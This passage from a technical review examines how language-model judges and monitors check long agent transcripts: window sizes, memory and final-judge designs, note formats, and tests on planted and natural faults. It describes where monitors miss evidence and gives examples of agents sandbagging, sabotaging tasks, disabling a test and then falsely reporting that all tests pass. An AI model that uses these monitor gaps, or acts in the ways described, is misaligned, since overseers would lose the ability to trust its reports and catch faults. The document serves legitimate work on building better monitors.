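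Document and memory systems mostly use small overlaps. Wu and colleagues use about 10 percent. *LLMs for LLMs* adds a bridging chunk made from the end of one chunk and the start of the next. If the bridge takes half of each, this is the same as using windows of length W with a stride of W/2.

Qiu and colleagues compared 23 settings, with windows of 10 to 50 messages and overlaps of up to 60 percent, and chose an overlap of 20 percent. They rated each setting by how well its windows stayed on one topic, how well the overlap preserved continuity and how much extra work the overlap caused. None of these criteria measures whether a judge would reach the right verdict.

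### When two windows show the same fault

A fault in the overlap between two windows appears in both. If two flags fail a run, that fault can fail it by itself, while the same fault in the middle of a window cannot. Averaging window scores gives it twice the weight. Under the any-failure rule, a second flag changes nothing, but overlap adds windows, which produce more false alarms. In the earlier fifty-chunk example, a 20 percent overlap would raise the number of windows to about 62 and the false-fail rate from 64 to 71 percent, if errors were still independent.

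Qiu and colleagues avoid duplicates by letting the model read the overlap between windows for context but record only what is new in the current window. Wu and colleagues average the two predictions for a boundary that appears twice. A judge of agent runs could instead give the step number with each flag, so a program can merge flags on the same step.

Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, a judge may have to assess an action before seeing its result. This happens when the action is the last step in one window and its result is the first new step in the next. The next window shows both, but by then the action is no longer new. Ending each window after a tool result avoids this problem.

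### How OwlSight reads long inputs

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and estimates the probability that it shows a described behaviour, such as deception. The monitor reads inputs of up to 32,768 tokens whole and splits longer ones into windows that overlap by 6,144 tokens. It repeats the task and the description of the behaviour in each window, then averages the two highest window scores.

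By the arithmetic above, this adds at least 23 percent more reading on long inputs, and any two passages within 6,144 tokens of each other always share a window. Averaging the top two scores also makes the result depend on where the cuts fall. Suppose a window scores 0.9 if it contains the behaviour and 0.1 if it doesn't. A single instance in the overlap appears in two windows, so the average is 0.9, but an instance outside the overlap appears in only one, so the average is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, only the first would raise an alarm.

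Longer inputs also have more windows, which give more chances of a high score. If clean windows had independent, normally distributed scores, the top two would average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean with four windows and 1.27 with ten. Training used at most four windows per input, while evaluation uses them all. Yan and colleagues apply the same threshold to whole and split inputs, so long clean inputs may cause more false alarms.

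They tested only how windowing affected memory use. During training, it reduced peak memory by 25 to 49 percent on inputs of about 49,000 to 166,000 tokens. Reading whole inputs ran out of memory at about 208,000 tokens, while windowing still worked at 255,600. They did not compare accuracy with and without windows, or try other window sizes, overlaps or ways of combining scores.

The monitor's overall accuracy is weak evidence of how windowing affects it, because only some of the test inputs were long enough to split. Scores differed widely between two categories that included such inputs. When given specific descriptions of the behaviour, the monitor scored 97 out of 100 on deliberate underperformance but 18 on reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). The score multiplies the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases passed. The monitor also never receives tool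 outputs, so it couldn't check an action against its result even if one window covered everything.

### Giving each step its full history

A judge can avoid losing earlier information by reading each step together with everything before it, as in Pisupati and colleagues' dataset. It then has the early instructions, the totals and the repetitions, and lacks only what comes later. But the cost grows with the square of the run's length. For N steps of c tokens each, the judge reads:

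c(1 + 2 + … + N) = cN(N + 1)/2

The average run in *Interlock* had 84,000 tokens and 42 tool calls, or about 2,000 tokens per call. If the judge assessed each call as a step and reread all the history before it, it would read 1.8 million tokens, more than 21 times the transcript. For a run five times as long, it would read 44 million. Windows with a 20 percent overlap would take about 105,000 tokens for the shorter run and 525,000 for the longer. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the bill for repeated history.

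A compromise is to show the judge each step with only the last few before it. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the only direct test of how much history such a judge needs. GPT-4.1-mini read runs by coding agents one step at a time and had to flag harmful departures from the assigned task. Language models had written the 1,278 runs, which were 3 to 20 steps long, and half contained a violation.

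| Earlier steps shown | None | 3 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating runs flagged at any point | 58% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Violating runs first flagged at the violation or within three steps after it | 30% | 34% | 37% | 33% |
| Response time (milliseconds) | 510 | 620 | 710 | 850 |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that five steps of history works best and that older steps dilute the signal. Some history seems to help, but the gap between five steps and the full history is small enough to be due to chance. They don't report how false alarms changed with the amount of history. With five steps, the judge flagged 36 percent of the clean runs in this set, so a small gain in detection could come from the judge flagging more runs overall.

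The test also favours short histories, because each violation begins at a single identifiable step, such as copying out a password, and the average run has about 13 steps. The test could not include a spending limit broken over 68 steps.

The judge also did worse on longer runs when it saw only a short history. With five earlier steps shown, the share of detected violations that it flagged in time fell from 71 percent in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47 percent in runs of 15 to 20. Only the first flag counted, so each harmless step before the violation gave the judge another chance to flag too early.

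Developers can test window sizes on their own runs. Xu and colleagues choose a chunk size by trying each candidate on a few random documents and keeping the one that scores best. To do the same for a judge, developers would need labelled runs, including some with faults that span many steps, or the test would favour short windows.

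## Systems that pass notes between windows or up to a final judge

A judge that sees only one window can still help catch a fault that spans several if it writes down what a later judge will need. Developers can have these notes passed from one window to the next or up to a final judge.

The first is a running memory. The judge reads the windows in order, each with a short summary of everything before it, and after each window returns its findings and an updated summary. A run of K windows takes K calls, made one after another, although a developer can process many runs at once.

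The second is a final judge, which reads notes from the window judges instead of the transcript. Each window's judge works independently, so the first K of the K + 1 calls can run in parallel. If each call takes 20 seconds, a fifty-window run takes about 17 minutes with a running memory and 40 seconds with a final judge.

Neither design gives the judges much more to read. With windows of 10,000 tokens, a 1,000-token memory adds about 10 percent, and a final judge reading fifty 500-token notes adds 5 percent. If the notes are too long for one call, other judges can first merge them in groups. Merging a thousand notes ten at a time takes 111 extra calls in three rounds. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a layered monitor like this at Anthropic in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, and they call the work early research.

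The designs also differ in what information each judge has. Suppose a coding agent disables a failing test at step 15 and writes that it will restore it later. With a running memory, the judges of later windows can check whether it does. If the judges work in parallel, those reading later windows have no record of that statement, so the final judge has to work out from their combined notes that the test was due to be restored. But the final judge has notes from both before and after any step, so it can drop an objection to step 15 if the agent restored the test at step 60.

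*CyberEvolver* (2026), a system for self-improving cybersecurity agents, summarizes its logs in chunks and includes a preview of the previous chunk with each one. The preview comes from the raw log, not from another call's output, so the calls can still run in parallel. But it reaches back only one chunk, so it would not help with a promise made three windows earlier.

| Design | Calls | Rounds of calls | What the judge of a window knows about the rest of the run |
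|---|---|---|---|
| Running memory | K | K | A summary of all earlier windows |
| Final judge | K + 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Previews and a final judge | K + 1 | 2 | A preview of the previous window |
| Running memory and a final judge | K + 1 | K + 1 | A summary of all earlier windows |

### How STITCH judges a coding run

STITCH (Sliding-memory Trajectory Inference and Task Chunking Heuristic) combines a running memory with a final judge. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* introduced it in April 2026 for choosing coding agents' training data. A simple statistical model first uses features such as the number of lines changed and the share of tool calls that succeeded to discard runs that look unpromising. A language model then judges the remaining runs in windows.

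The splitter works on log entries, such as an action or a result. It is safe to cut after a tool result or when a new user instruction arrives, and unsafe while a tool call is waiting for its result. If the previous window ended at entry tₖ₋₁, the next one ends at:

tₖ = min(Sₖ ∪ {tₖ₋₁ + L_max})

Here Sₖ is the set of safe points at least L_min entries after the previous cut. The splitter cuts at the first safe point at or after the minimum length, or at the maximum length if there is none sooner. With a minimum of 20 entries and a maximum of 30, if entry 20 is a tool call and entry 21 is its result, the first window ends at entry 21. If the agent instead starts a slow batch of calls at entry 18 and no result arrives until entry 33, the window ends at entry 30 and separates the calls from their results.

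Most tool calls return a result straight away, so most windows will be barely longer than the minimum. The minimum therefore largely determines how many windows there are and how often the judge rewrites its memory.

For each window Bₖ, the judge also receives the memory mₖ₋₁, which is empty at the start:

(scored segmentsₖ, mₖ) = f(Bₖ, mₖ₋₁)

The judge divides the window into subtasks. For each subtask, it records the start and end, what the agent was doing, and a score from 1 to 10 for the quality of the agent's reasoning and the efficiency of its work. In the paper's examples, writing code and testing it smoothly scores high, repeated failed fixes that introduce new problems score low, and noticing a problem and fixing it scores in between.

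The final judge then reads the scored segments from all the windows and assesses whether the agent followed a coherent strategy, completed the task and avoided repeating work without making progress. It does not receive the memory, so if the memory records that the agent disabled a test but the segment summary describes this as "cleaned up the test suite", the final judge cannot tell that the test was disabled.

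STITCH can also extract only the segments that score above a threshold, even from a run that went badly overall.

### Training on the runs that STITCH selected

The paper tested STITCH by training models on the data it selected. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in Python. The baseline was ordinary rejection sampling, which keeps runs that pass a check on the result. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three attempts.

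| Model | Before training | Ordinary filtering | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 230B | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7, 355B | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

STITCH did better than ordinary filtering for every model, and by 9 points for the smallest. For the two largest models, the gain over no training was about 2 points, which the paper does not treat as clearly significant. On 128 Java problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved six more with STITCH than with ordinary filtering in one agent program and seven more in another. In a third experiment, on apps for Huawei's HarmonyOS, training raised the share of GLM-4.7's projects that compiled from 43 to 61 percent, but the experiment did not include ordinary filtering for comparison.

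The training gains are good evidence for STITCH as a whole, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of the memory or the splitting on judging. STITCH differs from ordinary filtering in at least three ways, any of which could account for the gain: the statistical pre-screening, the language model's judgments, and training only on the tokens judged valuable. The developers could have tested the memory by running the same system with the memory always empty, and the splitting by comparing it with fixed-length windows, or with a whole-transcript judge on the runs short enough for one. They also did not check the judge's scores against human labels, so the results give no false-pass or false-fail rate.

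### What a note has to contain

Suppose the agent that disabled the test at step 15 runs the test suite at step 74, and the report shows 41 tests passed and one skipped. At step 90 it tells the user that all the tests pass. With windows of twenty steps, these events fall in three different windows. A final judge could catch the false claim from notes like these:

- Window 1: At step 15 the agent disabled the login test and said it would restore it. Not yet restored.
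- Window 4: At step 74 the test report showed 41 passed, 1 skipped.
- Window 5: At step 90 the agent told the user that all tests pass. No test report in this window.

The first note records an open obligation, which stays open until another note closes it. The second keeps the exact numbers, just as notes on the earlier office run would need to include both prices to show the overspending. The third records a claim and marks its evidence as missing. All three give step numbers so that someone can check them. A note such as "The agent dealt with a failing test and finished the task" would be useless to the final judge because it would be true of much of the run.

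A note's writer may not know which details will matter later. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Write Once, Check Many*. A 12-billion-parameter model read each run and wrote a factual record, or ledger, without being told which rules the run would be checked against. The same model then checked one rule at a time using only the ledger. Because the model read the whole run in one call when writing the ledger, the study tests the use of notes but not the splitting of runs into windows.

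The ledger's format affected what it kept. Nagarajan and colleagues looked at 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. A ledger in chronological prose kept that detail next to the action in 71 percent of cases, while one with seven fixed sections did so in 30 percent. One sectioned ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending rule. Training the writer raised the sectioned ledgers' rate to 57 percent.

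Even the prose ledgers lost some kinds of important evidence. On computer-use tasks, most of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how often a run that broke the rule got a higher suspicion score than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. On these tasks, the ledger scored 0.77, while the same model reading the full run scored 0.90. The ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said. In a telecom test where customers could also use tools, the ledgers often failed to record whether the agent or the customer had acted, which led to false alarms.

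*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found a similar loss in memory systems for long conversations. Systems that retrieved the original text answered questions better than those that retrieved extracted notes, and the difference was significant in all fourteen combinations of benchmark and grading model.

### How errors travel through notes

A running memory can lose a fact each time the judge rewrites it. If a fact from the first of fifty windows matters in the last, the judge has to record it once and then keep it through 48 rewrites. If the fact has a 98 percent chance of surviving each of these 49 steps, independently, it reaches the last window only 37 percent of the time. A note sent straight to a final judge has to survive only the first writing. A program could avoid the rewrites by storing each fact in a list the judge can add to but not edit, though the list would keep growing.

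A model that can add to its notes but not change them also preserves its mistakes. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had models read long court records and fill in a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and the settlement terms. In one method, the model read the records in chunks of 16,000 tokens and updated the checklist after each, keeping existing entries or adding new ones. It missed few facts, but wrong entries from early chunks stayed in the checklist. The best model with this method scored 38.8 out of 100. It scored 43.5 when it searched the records with tools and could replace entries. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when it read each record whole, though part of that lead may come from using a different model. A judge that kept notes in chunks this way would probably catch many faults but also fail good runs because of early misreadings.

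Notes in the final-judge design can contain invented faults too. If 2 percent of notes on clean windows contain one, independently, a final judge that accepts every note fails 64 percent of good fifty-window runs, the same share as the any-failure rule in the earlier example. If the judge rejected half of the false reports, it would still fail 39 percent of good runs, and if it rejected nine in ten, it would fail about 10 percent.

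The final judge needs something to check a report against if it is to have good reason to dismiss a false one. In *CyberEvolver*, the summarizer marks important results and a program attaches the original text to the summary. Dou and colleagues require their tool-using model to store a quotation and its location with every entry. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the transcript-scanning program Inspect Scout numbers messages continuously across segments, so that a reference in any segment's explanation leads back to the right message.

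Adding the full log of actions and results to the prose ledger can raise or lower accuracy. When Nagarajan and colleagues did this, accuracy on the computer-operation tasks rose from 0.77 to 0.88. But in a different set of runs, accuracy on rules that required combining several facts fell from 0.78 to 0.69. The log in those runs was about fourteen times as long as the ledger, and the extra text may have made the key facts in the ledger harder to find.

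### Comparisons with judges that read the whole run

Nagarajan and colleagues' ledger reader did better than whole-run readers on those same rules for combining facts, such as not emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. With false alarms limited to about 10 percent, it caught 60 percent of violations. The same model reading the full run caught 6 percent, and a 31-billion-parameter model caught 45 percent. The larger model did better than the ledger reader on another set of rules, which required counting orders and adding up payments.

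The advantage may come from listing the facts before deciding rather than from having a separate judge read them. When the 12-billion-parameter model read the full run but had to list the relevant actions first, its accuracy was 0.77, against 0.78 for the ledger, and the difference was not significant. The ledger more clearly helps by saving tokens when there are many rules to check. Eight separate checks took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one. For a single check, writing the ledger took more tokens than it saved.

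*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage judge for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The judge, called the Universal Verifier, divides the evidence by requirement instead of by time. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, picks the most relevant few, and writes down what each one shows about that criterion. It then scores all the criteria together, giving the screenshot evidence priority over the agent's claims, and decides whether the task succeeded.

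Rosset and colleagues compared it with two existing judges. WebVoyager's judge reads all the screenshots in one call, or the last 30 if there are too many. WebJudge selects the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole. The table shows the error rates of all three judges against human labels when each used GPT-5.2.

| Judge | False passes, 140 internal runs | False fails, 140 internal runs | False passes, 106 external runs | False fails, 106 external runs |
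|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on the internal runs, but its developers had used those runs to refine it. On the external runs, which are a fairer test, it accepted far fewer bad runs than WebVoyager's judge but rejected more good ones.

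Rosset and colleagues credit the improvement to how the verifier handles screenshots. But the verifier also uses written criteria, checks separately for unwanted side effects, and reads the list of actions, which WebVoyager's judge does not get. They estimate that better criteria alone produced about half of the gain in agreement with humans during development. Their further tests changed the underlying model but not the design, so it is still unknown how much the notes contributed.

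Nagarajan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kale and colleagues, which found that combining hierarchical and sequential monitoring helped weaker models monitor stronger agents. Those two methods resemble the two designs here.

None of these studies compares a final judge with a fixed rule applied to the same window judgments. Inspect Scout would make that test fairly easy. According to Meridian Labs, its default for a yes-or-no question is to answer yes if any segment's answer is yes. A developer can replace that rule with a language model that reads each segment's answer and explanation. Both versions would start from the same segment results, so any difference would come from how they were combined. But the explanations might omit details needed to find faults that span windows. For example, a judge that answers "no" to "Did the agent break the spending limit?" may not mention a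 price that counts towards the total across windows.

### Notes for human reviewers

The final reader of the notes can also be a person. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes one such method, called Automated Information Triage. Experts first decide what the evaluation is meant to establish, what counts as success, and which milestones and outputs matter. Scanners and language-model judges then examine the transcript and the agent's output files. They produce an account of the run, a list of key decision points, and evidence linked to its source for an expert to review. The abstract leaves open whether the signals are valid, whether they carry over to other tasks, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes making the judgment.

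Transect, the analysis package introduced earlier, has a similar purpose. Its report places labels for the agent's activities on a timeline, along with operator messages and token use, and links each label to its place in the transcript. For one long AI research run, Pilditch and Voudouris had a judge label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 82 percent of the outputs, though they note that consistent labels can still be wrong.

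The judge labelled only two outputs as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and Voudouris suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the judge missed some because it could give each output only one label. A reviewer can check those two labels by following their source links, but the links don't help find hypotheses the judge overlooked. Source links therefore help reviewers catch invented findings much more than omissions. To estimate how much the judge misses, someone has to read a sample of the unflagged transcript.

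Reviewers may also accept a judge's findings too readily. Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge runs on their own, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The reviewers changed 16.6 percent of their judgments about whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had pointed out failures the reviewers had missed, but some reviewers may have deferred to it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Mixing a few deliberately false findings into the reports would show how often reviewers defer.

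## Controlled tests of judges on known faults and on chunks versus whole transcripts

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a developer needs runs whose faults are already known. People can label the faults in a run, but they miss some. Mohammadi avoided this problem by writing a script that handles every refund request correctly, then adding known faults to its runs.

### Planting one fault in a correct run

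The script always takes six steps. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds the money or escalates the case, and replies. A second program makes one edit to this sequence and replays it, so every result in the faulty run comes from the support-desk software. Mohammadi made 50 faulty runs of each of six types and added 100 clean runs, for 400 in total.

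The table gives the share of each type that each judge flagged. Both judges were the same 14-billion-parameter model. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step-checking judge received every step, with instructions to check each one against the shop's procedure.

| Fault | The edit | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
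| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | No | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped check | Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Ignored result | Refunds an amount the check did not authorise | No | 76% | 100% |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 96% |
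| Invented promise | Adds a false promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge's percentages for the first four faults do not measure detection, because the replies it read were the same as those in the correct runs.

### Why the catch rate misleads

Mohammadi addresses this with the subtraction introduced earlier, called *paired discrimination*. It is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their *clean parents* (the correct runs they were made from) that it flags. A perfect judge scores +1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores 0 on average.

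| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14B model, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B model, checking each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B model, checking each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B model had the highest catch rate of the four. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.85, but a judge would get about the same score by flagging every run in this set. The model also gave only 15 different explanations for its 400 verdicts.

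The paired figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 clean ones, and they weight each parent by the number of faults made from it, so they don't equal the first column minus the second. The weighting matters because the reply-only judge flagged some kinds of request much more often than others, even when the run was correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Two of the fault types can occur only where a refund is due, so the faulty set contained more of the requests that this judge flags anyway. It flagged 54.5 percent of the 200 faulty runs whose replies were unchanged. Subtracting its overall false alarm rate of 33 percent would give a detection rate of more than 21 points, when the correct figure is zero.

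The catch rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the faults. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the model-serving software, its catch rates on the same four types fell from 34–76 percent to 20–26 percent, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored the severity of failures in 2,904 coding runs from 1 to 10, and some were systematically harsher than others. At a fixed cutoff, a harsher model will flag more faulty runs even if it is no better at telling them from clean ones.

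### Separating the view from the instruction

The step-checking judge read each run whole, so its advantage is not evidence for chunking. The two judges also differed in both their input and their task. In October 2026, Mohammadi ran all four combinations of input and task with the 14B model, and also judged the missing parents so that all 300 faults had a pair.

| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Clean runs flagged | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed | Paired, all faults |
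|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

Showing the judge the steps improved paired discrimination more than instructing it to check them. With the step-checking instruction, showing the steps raised the score from +0.16 to +0.84. The instruction itself added 0.18 when the steps were shown, but made almost no difference without them.

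The extra instruction helped mainly with less consequential faults. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tool calls.

### Invented promises and natural failures

None of these judges was good at finding invented promises. Mohammadi used four false sentences, and the original step-checking judge's results depended heavily on the wording. It flagged all eight replies that promised a €10 voucher, but only one of the 42 that contained any of the other three sentences. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with 92 percent confidence.

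A keyword search found that 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for missed promises discussed the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented content and accepted it, so the judge had not simply ignored the replies. A separate call that checks each claim in the reply against the tool results might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model act as the agent in 60 further runs, and the fixed rules or a check of the outcome found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote an answer that sounded like a resolution, whereas in the planted early stops the agent only told the customer it would get back to them.

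### Chunks against whole transcripts

An August 2026 experiment compared judging transcripts in chunks with judging them whole. It used 553 transcripts from the MALT dataset, each up to 150,000 tokens long. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published MALT with human-reviewed labels. The agent behaved normally in 293 of the runs and underperformed in the other 260 in one of six ways, such as pretending to be a weaker model.

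GPT-4.1 mini scored each run from 0 to 100 for signs of this behaviour, once from the whole transcript and once in chunks of 20 messages, using the same prompt both times. The threshold for flagging a run was 50. The chunked judge's score for a run was its highest chunk score, so one high-scoring chunk was enough to flag the run, as under the any-failure rule.

| What the agent did | Whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
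|---|---|
| Left part of the task unsolved | About 93% |
| Imitated a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the work | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | A small share |
| Reasoned about irrelevant parts of the task | None (both judges missed all 53) |
| Gave up with the means to continue | None (both judges missed all 17) |

These percentages are shares of the whole-transcript judge's misses, not catch rates. Recovering 93 percent of 40 misses would be a much larger gain than 93 percent of 5. The gain was probably large for partly solved tasks, because the whole-transcript judge caught almost none of those runs at around 55,000 tokens.

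All of the chunked judge's errors were misses, so it flagged none of the 293 normal runs. That is surprising because false alarms accumulate over many chunks, although the true false-alarm rate could still be just over 1 percent. The chunked judge therefore did not find more bad runs just by flagging more runs of every kind. But the normal runs were not clean versions of the bad ones, so this is weaker evidence than a test on matched pairs would give. The result may also depend on easy examples, because all the categories except giving up came from agents that had been prompted to show the behavior, and METR warns that prompted examples are often obvious.

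The experiment was a 30-hour project with one small judge, one chunk size and one combination rule. It gave the chunked judge several chances to flag each run and the whole-transcript judge only one. Extra chances can help even without splitting, as repeated readings did with the invented promises in Mohammadi's study. A fairer comparison would let the whole-transcript judge read each run as many times as there are chunks and use its highest score.

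### Does chunking help because the evidence is local?

The researchers suggest that chunking helped because the revealing messages were close together. A chunk isolates those messages, whereas a whole-transcript judge has to weigh them against thousands of tokens of ordinary work. They saw this pattern in the samples they examined but did not measure how spread out the evidence was.

The results support part of this explanation. A chunk's score depends only on its 20 messages, and the judge raised no false alarms on normal runs. So when chunking caught a fault that the whole-transcript judge missed, a single chunk probably contained enough evidence. The results don't show that the evidence was more scattered in the categories where chunking helped less. The whole-transcript judge also failed on all 70 runs in the last two categories, so scattered evidence alone cannot explain those failures.

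It is less certain that the surrounding text caused the misses. GPT-4.1 mini can take in a million tokens, and in OpenAI's tests it found a planted fact at every position. But finding a fact is easier than using it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 30,000 extra tokens in its input retrieved the relevant information 83 percent of the time, but its accuracy on a task that used the information fell from 96 to 11 percent.

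In the MALT experiment, chunking helped on both shorter and longer transcripts. It should have helped little on the shorter ones if extra text were the whole explanation. Both judges also caught more refusals as transcripts got longer, the opposite of what we would expect if extra text diluted the evidence, though longer refusals may simply contain more evidence.

Stronger support comes from an experiment that placed the same harmful actions in short and long coding transcripts. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed them 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. The evidence of harm was deliberately confined to one part of each transcript, and only the surrounding text changed. Reminding the judge of its task after every tool call helped it find obvious actions but not subtle ones, so reminders may give developers some of the benefit of splitting the transcript.

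Long inputs can also cause the opposite error. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that, above 30,000 tokens, standard judges gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones.

Researchers could test the locality explanation directly by having people mark the messages that reveal each fault, then comparing how much chunking helps when those messages are close together and when they are far apart.

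### Other tests that keep the judge the same

*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of judging 62 runs by a phone-operating agent, 38 of which had failed. In the split version, a model wrote a note on each step from the task, the action and the screenshot taken before the action. The same model then received all the notes and the last screenshot in a final call. In the whole-run version, the final call used nearly the same prompt but included the raw screenshots and actions instead of the notes. In the third version, the model received only the last screenshot. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

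| Model | Input to the final call | False passes (of 38) | False fails (of 24) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Whole run | 26 | 0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Step notes and last screenshot | 8 | 2 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Last screenshot only | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Whole run | 8 | 5 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Step notes and last screenshot | 7 | 5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Last screenshot only | 1 | 13 | 77% |

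Notes greatly reduced Qwen's false passes but changed GPT-4o's total by only one run, so the benefit of splitting depended on how well the model handled the whole run. For Qwen, keeping only the last screenshot was almost as accurate as using notes, with fewer false passes and more false fails. Much of its trouble with whole runs may have come from the number of images. The notes also turned images into text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of splitting from that of the conversion.

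Notes can also help when no single chunk contains all the evidence. One task required the agent to open two articles, and the notes made it possible to detect in the final call that the agent had opened only one. Taking the highest score from separate chunks would not reliably catch this omission.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, varied the window length more precisely. Their judges reviewed an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out, in windows of one to eight actions. Each faulty window had a clean twin that differed only in the last action, and the score was again the share of faulty windows rejected minus the share of clean ones rejected. These are the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on retail tasks:

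| Actions in the window | Faulty windows rejected | Clean windows rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | +0.35 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | +0.60 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | +0.35 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | +0.11 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | +0.04 |

The catch rate was highest with windows of eight actions, but at that length the judge could barely tell faulty windows from clean ones. All six judges did best with windows of one or two actions, both on retail tasks and on tasks that used several apps. Combining window lengths did not help. When an action was rejected if any of the five windows ending at it led to a rejection, all six judges rejected every clean retail example.

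This does not show that windows of one or two actions are best for judging finished runs, because the planned actions had no results yet, and a longer window left out more of the evidence needed to judge its last action. When Han and colleagues supplied the results, the Llama model rejected 29 percent of clean eight-action windows instead of 94 percent, and the difference rose from +0.04 to +0.49. Adding filler text instead barely changed the false alarms. Two actions remained the best length on the retail tasks even with results supplied, but that comparison rests on only 31 clean examples. On the multi-app tasks, supplying results removed only 38 percent of the increase in false alarms that came with longer windows.

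*Traj-CoA* (2025) describes a system that predicts lung cancer risk by reading patient records in chunks and passing summaries along. With the total length fixed at 80,000 tokens, chunks of 8,000 gave better predictions than chunks of 2,000 or 16,000. The paper's explanation is that small chunks require too many rewrites of the summary, while large ones make details easy to miss. The test used a single random seed, and predicting cancer from medical records is a different task from finding a fault in an agent run. No comparable test of chunk sizes seems to have been published for judges of finished agent runs.

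## Selection experiments comparing minimum, mean, product and last-step scores

Researchers who build process reward models for mathematics often try several rules for combining the same step scores. These experiments isolate the effect of the rule because the solutions and their scores stay the same. The task is selection, where the reward model is used to pick a correct solution from several attempts at one problem.

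### How a selection experiment works

1. A language model writes N solutions to a maths problem.
2. A process reward model scores every step of every solution.
3. A combination rule turns each solution's step scores into one number.
4. The solution with the highest number wins. Researchers call this *best-of-N* selection.
5. The researchers check the winner's final answer and repeat the process over many problems to get an accuracy.

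Accuracy has a ceiling, because no rule can choose a correct solution if all N are wrong. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of problems. It averaged 66.7 percent with one attempt, and a perfect choice among eight attempts would have reached 75.7 percent. Choosing the most common answer, without a reward model, gave 68.7 percent, so a combination rule could have improved on that by at most 7 percentage points.

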